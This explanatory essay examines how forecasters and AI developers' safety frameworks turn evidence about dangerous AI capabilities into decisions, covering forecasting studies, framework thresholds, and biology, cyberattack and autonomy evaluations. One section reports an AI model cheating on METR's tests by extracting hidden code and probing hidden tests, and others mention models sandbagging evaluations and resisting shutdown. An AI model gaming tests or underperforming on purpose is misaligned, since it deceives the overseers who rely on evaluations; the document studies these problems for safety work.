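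One sceptic, James, listed his objections to a possible METR finding before there was one, so observers can hold him to them. He wrote that the AI might barely have the abilities or show them only in a test, that it might not harm anyone or be able to improve itself, and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. If METR found an AI that was easily capable of all three abilities and was already using them outside a test, James could no longer raise his first two objections.

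### Room for interpretation

Most of the other participants gave a number without a list like James's, and a question's wording can leave them a lot of freedom to interpret it later. Rosenberg and colleagues, crediting the suggestion to Alex Lawsen, give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A worried person may picture a system fighting off governments, while a sceptic may picture a minor incident that meets the criteria on a technicality. Both could honestly say how they would update, then find that the actual event was not the one they had in mind. One participant complained that a similar question depended entirely on who was judging, which made the forecast "essentially meaningless".

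An event can also be evidence of two things. In the table, AI killing large numbers of people would make the sceptics more worried but the worried group less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute explained in a reply to a reader that such incidents might make governments and companies take the danger seriously. The worried participants already thought AI was dangerous, so they would mainly learn how society responded, while the sceptics would learn that AI was dangerous.

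The worried participants forecast in writing that they would become less worried after deadly incidents, so an observer can check whether they do. Without that forecast, the change would look like selective reading, since a person who already fears AI could describe a quiet decade as a warning and a disaster as a turning point. They might still pick the interpretation afterwards if they don't specify in the forecast which government response would reassure them. A fuller rule would include one number for a disaster followed by strong regulation and another for a disaster that governments ignored.

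Both groups also gave a lot of weight to their own side's opinions. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the worried group it was whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. This is reasonable if those people are good judges who will have learned something new. But it is a weak safeguard against selective reading, because a group whose members wait for one another to change their minds can dismiss the same evidence together.

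The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that this may or may not be bias. Worried participants who trust long arguments on most subjects have a consistent standard, which could be mistaken, but trusting them only about AI may be special pleading. The study can't show which is true because it covered only one subject. Sceptics may also be special pleading if they demand demonstrations about AI but accept theoretical arguments elsewhere.

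Part of the disagreement is about timing. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The median probability of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years was 40% among the worried participants and 30% among the sceptics. Events before 2030 can do little to settle whether something will happen in this century or a later one. These participants recorded their dates in advance, whereas Tetlock's experts often said they had only been wrong about timing after the deadline had passed.

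### Whether anyone moved as promised

The participants' forecasts changed during the eight weeks, though not according to any rule. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because regulators and the public had responded to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 more seriously than they had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%.

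The direction of these changes fits the group's stated views. The median worried participant's estimate would be 18% if AI regulation passed by 2030 and 28% if it didn't. But regulation was only a prospect in May 2023, and nobody had said beforehand how much a change in public mood should change an estimate. Halving an estimate because of that mood may have been right, or an overreaction to an exciting two months.

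Stated updates also seem to depend on how much thought goes into them. Participants answered two nearly identical versions of the METR question, spending about ten minutes on one and an hour on the other. After a positive finding, the median sceptic would have moved to 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the longer one. The worried group's median probability that METR would find the abilities was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one. If another 50 minutes of thought can change a forecaster's rule fourfold, a later departure from it may only mean that the original number was a rough guess.

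In July 2023 and again in early 2024, McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters for the probability of extinction. In the second survey, seven of them also worked through combinations of events. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. These changes were bigger than the average update the group had promised for most of the questions in the study. The researchers couldn't tell whether recent events had caused the increases or the exercise had made the forecasters think harder.

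The survey of combinations came closer than the single questions to a complete rule, because it recorded in advance how forecasters would respond to a mix of alarming and reassuring results, which the single questions left open. It covered four events: an extinction-level pathogen becoming feasible, AI shutting people out of important parts of life, AI causing mass deaths without an adequate response, and a developer having to shut down an AI that sought power. Each superforecaster gave a probability of extinction for all 16 combinations of yes and no. On average, their probability would be 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened and 0.3 times its current level if none did.

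Most of the questions in the two studies resolve in 2030 or later. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants for new estimates once the first questions resolve, and comparing these with what the trees predicted. Outsiders can't do this for the worried participants and sceptics individually, because Rosenberg and colleagues identify them only by aliases. The participants will also have learned many things by then that the questions didn't cover, so a mismatch won't prove that someone read the evidence selectively. It would be more telling if people kept their promises when the evidence suited them and found exceptions when it didn't, as Tetlock found.

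The two studies are also not independent. All eight superforecasters in the first had taken part in the second, and many of the worried participants appear in both. Agreement between the studies is therefore mainly evidence that the same small circle of people gave similar answers twice.

### Revising a forecast in public

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revise their predictions in public without committing to a fixed rule. One of their forecasts is for the arrival of an *automated coder*, an AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. The forecast draws on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Between 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo changed his date for the automated coder partly because of new data and partly because he lowered his estimate of the task length it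 would need to handle from three years to one.

Unlike new data, a new requirement changes what the existing data mean, so it can move the forecast without any new measurement. As a simplified example, suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months. Lowering the required length from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about 11 months. If the length doubles every four months, the same change brings the date forward by only about six months.

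Lowering the requirement could well be right, for example if experience shows that AI can take over a company's programming without mastering three-year projects. But a forecaster's hopes or fears about the conclusion can influence that judgement, and readers who see only the new date can't tell how much of the change depends on it. A forecaster can show this by first publishing the date the new data give under the old requirement, then the date under the new one.

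## What the safety frameworks fix in advance

A safety framework is an update rule that ends in an action. If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer will protect it better or hold it back. How much the framework settles beforehand depends on whether it names the test and the passing score, leaves a safety margin, and sets dates for testing. It also depends on whether the framework specifies who decides if a model has crossed the threshold, what happens if the evidence is missing, which safeguards follow and by when, and who may change the rule.

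The table applies these questions to three frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is version 2.2, the fullest of the company's if-then policies, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's thresholds that September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1.

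| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named test? | No | No | No |
| Passing score? | No | No | No; it has "alert thresholds" but gives no values |
| Safety margin? | Model must be "sufficiently far below" the threshold | The High level gives warning of the Critical one | Alert thresholds come "marginally earlier" than the real ones |
| How often? | After a set gain in performance or six months of improvements | For each deployment the framework covers | Before a new model's first outside release, then after material changes |
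| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Evidence missing? | Treats the threshold as crossed | Takes a cautious upper estimate if a model may be underperforming on purpose | No general rule |
| Which safeguards? | A predefined standard for security and misuse | High: security and misuse safeguards; Critical: halt development | A recommended security level, with other measures chosen case by case |
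| By when? | At once, or interim measures of equal strength | High: before release; Critical: during development | Before outside release |
| Who changes the rule? | The board, after consulting an outside trust | The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes |

### Abilities described in prose

All three developers describe dangerous abilities in words and leave their staff to decide which test results would demonstrate them. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, compared with the online resources of 2023. OpenAI asks whether it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional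 expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Two careful people could read the same results and disagree about whether the help was significant or meaningful, or whether the expected harm was severe.

Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a more detailed list of worrying abilities, which it planned to share with government institutes but not with the public. This sensibly avoids giving terrorists a checklist, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a result matched an item on the list.

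A few thresholds contain numbers, mostly those for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, while better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold a year and improvements made after training a further threefold. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold a year. A model crosses the upper research threshold if it could compress two years of this progress into one, a gain of 35², which Anthropic rounds to 1,000-fold. The threefold figure is an informal estimate, and if the true figure were two, the threshold would be about 550-fold.

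One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. A doubling in the speed of AI progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which could fit either.

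Other dangers have no threshold. OpenAI sets thresholds only for abilities that meet five criteria, one of which is being measurable. It was still only researching an AI's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks and promised continuing assessments instead. It makes sense not to invent a threshold for something nobody can measure, but without one the developer has to decide what the evidence means after seeing it.

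Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Both points are fair, since a test written two years before a model may be useless by the time that model exists. But a developer could keep most of the flexibility by specifying the tests, and how it will interpret the results, shortly before training each model.

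### Margins and testing dates

A safety margin must cover the progress a model can make between tests. Anthropic measures progress in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. Its original policy had a sixfold buffer below each threshold and called for new tests after a fourfold increase. A model that started just outside the buffer would still need a 1.5-fold increase to reach the threshold when the next tests were due.

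The 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold buffer, on the grounds that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. Staff had to forecast informally how much a model might improve before the next round. The revision also let improvements made after training accumulate for up to six months before new tests, rather than three, because testing every three months had left teams too little time to test well. At the growth rates in Anthropic's estimate, a fourfold increase from computing power and algorithms takes about seven months, so the six-month limit would usually apply first.

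Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to warn that a model might become dangerous before the next full assessment. If a model reaches one, the company analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. If it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable, the plan "may include updating the alert threshold". This could be the right response to a badly placed threshold, but without published values, nobody outside the company can see how far the threshold moved or how often this happens.

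### Showing that an ability is absent

Anthropic's policy required the company to apply stronger safeguards if its tests left unclear whether a model had reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice build a weapon. Staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold by testing a version without safety training, using the prompting and tools a realistic attacker might use. If they couldn't, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

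Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if the company's assessment indicates that the model has reached no dangerous level, and requires safeguards if it indicates that the model has reached one. It has no general rule for an inconclusive assessment, but it does have one for the level covering stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. OpenAI likewise ties its safeguards to models that cross a threshold, although it takes into account that a model may deliberately underperform in tests.

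The choice of default matters most in the *grey zone*, where there is no strong case that the risk is low or that it is high. In the earlier example, the prior probability of danger is 10%, and a test triples the odds of danger after an alarm and halves them after a clean result. Suppose one developer needs safeguards unless it can bring the probability below 5%, and another needs them only if the probability rises above 50%. The first must apply safeguards until it has two clean results, while the second can go without them until it has three alarms. If neither runs the test, only the first must apply safeguards.

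Requiring developers to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore removes their incentive to skip a test that might raise concern, but it also puts more harmless models under burdensome restrictions. Applying safeguards because an ability can't be ruled out is called *precautionary activation*. Anthropic expected it might have to do this for "a substantial period" before its models were demonstrably close to a threshold.

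Even Anthropic's policy did not fix how strong the evidence had to be. It called for "strong evidence" and left the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide what qualified. In the example, it takes two clean results to bring the probability below 5% and four to bring it below 1%. If the two executives choose between those thresholds after seeing two clean results, they are also deciding whether the evidence is strong enough.

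OpenAI has since moved towards requiring proof of safety. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still writing the framework to formalise these practices. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before outside release.

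### What follows, and how a developer gets out

The strictest-sounding action in the three documents is OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" when a model has a Critical ability. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. So the framework fixes when work stops but lets OpenAI decide later, with a valuable model on hold, the conditions for restarting. Google DeepMind also lets itself choose specific protections after a model has reached a dangerous level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate.

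Anthropic had specified more of its next standard, ASL-3. The standard listed the attackers that its security had to withstand, such as criminal hackers and terrorist groups, and Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or related work. If it couldn't meet the standard at once, it had to use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, and it would not train anything equally capable until the security was in place. But version 2.2 narrowed the list by excluding all sophisticated insiders. The previous version had explicitly excluded only a smaller group working for states.

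A list of safeguards is of little use without a standard for judging whether they work. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch found OpenAI's second version clearer than the first, but complained that its sections on safeguards didn't state how much assurance the safeguards should provide. Without such a standard, a developer could adopt every safeguard on the list and still have made only a weak commitment.

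All three companies can also relax their requirements in response to competitors. Under its escape clause, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Google DeepMind considers rivals' weaker protections when deciding whether its own release adds much risk, but has no separate clause for them.

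The argument for such clauses is that a rival's release can make a safeguard nearly useless. In the earlier example, a safeguard that cost 1 unit and averted a harm of 20 was worth having if the probability of danger was above 5%. If a rival has already released an equally capable model without protection, attackers can use that model instead. The safeguard might then avert a harm of only 2, and it would be worth having only if the probability were above 50%. A developer that kept it would lose customers while protecting very few people.

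But if several developers reason this way, each can point to the others, and the standard falls for all of them. The clauses also leave room for selective reading, because a company knows less about a rival's unreleased model than about its own and has more to gain from believing that the rival is close to a threshold. Anthropic's "on track to imminently pass" is especially open to this, since it can apply before the rival has done anything. A safer clause would require an outsider to confirm the rival's position and would restore the safeguard by default after a fixed time.

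### Scores for the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can check their judgements. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

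They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could improve their governance a lot by copying each other, for example by appointing an executive responsible for risk, as Anthropic had. Copying would help less with analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, because a company that adopted every best practice in that area would still score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many commitments also depended on phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions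 as important as pausing development.

These percentages measure the frameworks against an ideal that the raters helped to choose. All the raters worked at SaferAI at the time, and their criteria follow earlier work led by one of them, Siméon Campos. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, that scoring involves judgement, and that a written commitment may not match what a company does. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the documents leave open than of how safe each company is. They also predate the 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

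The frameworks look better on a simple count of their features. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve policies, of which nine contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development, according to the summary in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). But few developers have made their thresholds precise.

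### Turning thresholds into numbers

Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the companies' thresholds into a common unit. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much harm would result, so a model could cross the first without crossing the second. For each type of attack, they calculate the expected annual harm as

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

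The harm due to AI is this figure with AI minus the figure without it, summed over all types of attack. That total is then multiplied by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public service, lower if the developer restricts access, and possibly higher if the developer publishes the weights.

For example, suppose criminals attempt a type of attack 10,000 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 6%, the expected harm rises to $720 million, so AI is responsible for $220 million. Restricting access enough to lower the exposure factor to 0.1 would cut AI's share to $22 million.

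Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that to keep the added harm from a highly capable model below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level with public access, which implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. The permitted exposure would be about 7.5% if cybercrime actually cost $100 billion a year, and about 0.75% if it cost $1 trillion.

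The calculation makes the assumptions visible, so critics can dispute a success rate instead of arguing about the word "severe". But most of the inputs are the researchers' guesses, offered as illustrations. The researchers also compare annual harm from many attacks with a $1 billion benchmark that California's law applies to a single incident. Their finding that public access would exceed the benchmark holds across the interval for the cost of cybercrime, but the 1.5% target is much less secure. For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number.

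Their proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks doesn't use the dollar figures. Researchers would choose a number of attempts in advance, then run a model that many times through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and fixed software around the model. Stronger safeguards would apply once the model's rate of completing all 32 steps was distinguishable from zero. Fixing the budget is essential because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens gets models up to 59% further.

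This answers the questions about the test and the passing score better than any of the companies' frameworks, but its statistical rule has a flaw. The threshold applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero, which is meant to avoid relying on one lucky run. With the type of interval chosen, a single success meets this condition, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The rule should specify a minimum number of attempts, or a developer could stay below the threshold by running only a few.

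They also proposed the threshold in July 2026, three months after the release of the first models to complete the attack. It can bind developers of later models, but the result for the first ones was already known when the threshold was proposed.

OpenAI has proposed common limits based on a much more general measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4.

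Perplexity is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, although a measured value leaves little room for dispute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without approaching the perplexity limit. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

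### What the law requires

SB 53, the California law that makes large developers publish and follow a framework, sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could easily establish that a company had missed its own testing date, but would struggle to prove that a model's help to novices had been "meaningful".

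Anterola and colleagues describe both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition sets an amount of harm, but developers still have to work out which abilities could cause it and which test results would reveal those abilities.

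The European Union's code of practice sets stricter requirements for what a framework contains. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk, according to Stelling and colleagues. Neither the code nor the American laws provide a way to enforce a common minimum threshold across companies. Anterola and colleagues think enforcing one would require an oversight body with the power to demand audits and impose penalties.

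Developers may also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices match the requirements in California and Europe. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law. If courts treat only the newer document as the framework that California requires, OpenAI could break a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without being fined for it.

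## How evidence of dangerous capabilities arrives

Developers apply much the same procedure to every dangerous capability in a safety framework, but the tests differ widely in how long they take, how much capability they can measure and how they go wrong. An update rule that works for cyberattacks may therefore be useless for biology.

### Biology: quick tests and slow trials

The cheapest way to test a model's ability in biology is to give it a set of questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models outperform experts on such tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

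Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous if most harmless models pass too. If 95% of harmless models pass, the likelihood ratio for a pass is at most about 1.05, because no more than 100% of dangerous models can pass. A pass then raises a 10% prior probability of danger to at most about 10.5%. A rule that requires safeguards after a pass will cover nearly every new model, dangerous or not.

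Developers can replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that require an AI to interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than quiz questions are, but they still test the AI alone and don't measure whether a novice could carry out the experiment with its help.

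To find that out, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people from the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

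The preregistered main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

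Other results favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

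The pooled estimate draws on much more data than nine successes, so it may be the better guide to what the models did. But Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the fact, as they state. Readers can therefore cite the main outcome for reassurance or the 1.4 to sound an alarm. A safety rule that relied on this trial would have needed to specify beforehand which figure counted.

Even then, it would probably have given the result too much weight. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, roughly tripling the odds of success. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting this effect. If the test has a 5% false-positive rate, a null result has a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.05), or about 0.11. Someone who began with a 10% probability that AI triples the odds, and otherwise expected no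 effect, would drop to about 1%.

However, so few people finished that the trial had only about a 73% chance of detecting an AI that triples the odds. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.28, and the probability drops only to 3%. For an AI that doubles the odds, the chance of detection was 36%, so the ratio is 0.67 and the probability drops to 7%. A better rule would make the weight of the result depend on how many people in the control group finish, for example by treating the trial as inconclusive if fewer than a tenth do.

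### Why the trial can't settle the question for newer models

The participants used models from mid-2025, and six months passed between the last session and publication. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Many participants weren't skilled at getting help from AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might use AI better. But the trial may also overstate what a novice could do alone, because the laboratory and materials were already in place and some tasks were easier than the real ones.

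A later reanalysis suggests that bad advice held participants back more than the original figures implied. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as requesting the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most failures came from a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the participants' notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that 27 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate among those with the right pieces and method may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

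Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. That is a good reason to expect newer models to help novices more, but it doesn't show how much more, because novices still have to carry out the better advice in the laboratory. No one seems to have reported results from a laboratory trial of 2026 models by early November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis.

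The trial therefore doesn't show whether newer models are dangerous. If a rule depends on laboratory trials, its evidence will always be about models that developers have already replaced. The rule could apply a reassuring trial result only to models that score no higher on the quick tests than the models in the trial. When a new model scores higher, the old result no longer applies, and the rule's default holds until someone runs another trial. The quick tests are useful for this as long as scores aren't already too close to the maximum to show an improvement.

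### Cyberattacks: sudden jumps

Evidence about cyberattacks comes much faster, because a computer can run the whole test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Anterola and colleagues later used for their proposed threshold. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

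A rule that counted only complete attacks would have given no warning of this, even though the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already averaged 16 steps, compared with 22 for Claude Mythos Preview. When an attack requires many steps, steady improvement at each step tends to produce a sudden rise in complete attacks. If the steps are independent and a model has a 90% chance of completing each one, it completes all 32 about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, this rises to 19%, and at 98%, to 52%.

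An alert set at an average of half the steps would have gone off with Opus 4.6. That threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and in 2025 somebody might just as reasonably have chosen 24 steps. Still, recording partial progress gives a developer a basis for setting a safety margin, because a record of only complete attacks stays at zero until a model completes one, and by then no margin is left.

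In May, AISI tested a newer *checkpoint* of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the increase from three to six could easily be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

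AISI points out that capability can jump without a new model release. Under frameworks like Google DeepMind's, a released model needs reassessment only after material changes. If nobody has defined a material change, staff may decide that a new checkpoint isn't one and leave any jump in its capability unmeasured.

Predictions of when a model will reach a threshold have been just as unstable. Like METR, AISI estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months at 80% reliability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

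Suppose a developer's best model is three doublings short of a threshold. The developer has 24 months to prepare its safeguards at the November rate, and 14 at the February rate. When AISI recalculated the February estimate leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that the estimate didn't depend on any one earlier model, but couldn't show that the next two models would follow the same trend. Tests should therefore be frequent enough to cope with a faster rate than the current best estimate.

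These tests are also becoming too easy. The longest task in the set AISI uses for time horizons takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. To keep scores comparable between models, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, although it knows the limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A developer could use the capped score to follow the trend, but it would need a test with a realistic token limit to decide whether attackers could do serious damage.

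The tests can also overstate a model's abilities, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and models are not penalised for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their point that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber tests. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it is little evidence against a jump in capabilities, since AISI found that GPT-5.5 had also broken the trend.

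### Autonomy: one set of runs, three answers

METR measures time horizons for software tasks, usually at 50% reliability. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

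| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Success rates can differ widely depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if those attempts are excluded. The model would be below a 50% threshold under the first rule and above it under the other two, even though its behavior is the same.

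Here a rule fixed in advance prevents selective reading, as its supporters intend. METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, so the official figure would be 11.3 hours. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards at 16 hours, nobody could have chosen between 11.3 and 71 hours based on whether they wanted to launch the model or restrict it.

The figure might still be wrong. A model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. The rule also makes a model look less capable the more often METR catches it cheating, even though a habit of breaking restrictions is itself a concern. Cheating that METR fails to detect counts as success and raises the estimate. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats.

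Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise either. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Even the standard figure has an interval of 5 to 40 hours, so a 16-hour threshold falls well inside it.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models. This was sensible, but it replaced the fixed rule with discretion when the rule was hardest to apply. A developer could prepare for the same situation by deciding in advance how much cheating makes a result unusable. Above that level, the result would count as missing, and the rule's default would apply.

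### AI research: evidence inside the company

Outsiders can buy access to a model and test it, but they can't see how much it speeds up work at the company that made it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests don't reveal this. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

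Surveying staff is quick but unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's use of survey evidence, citing earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

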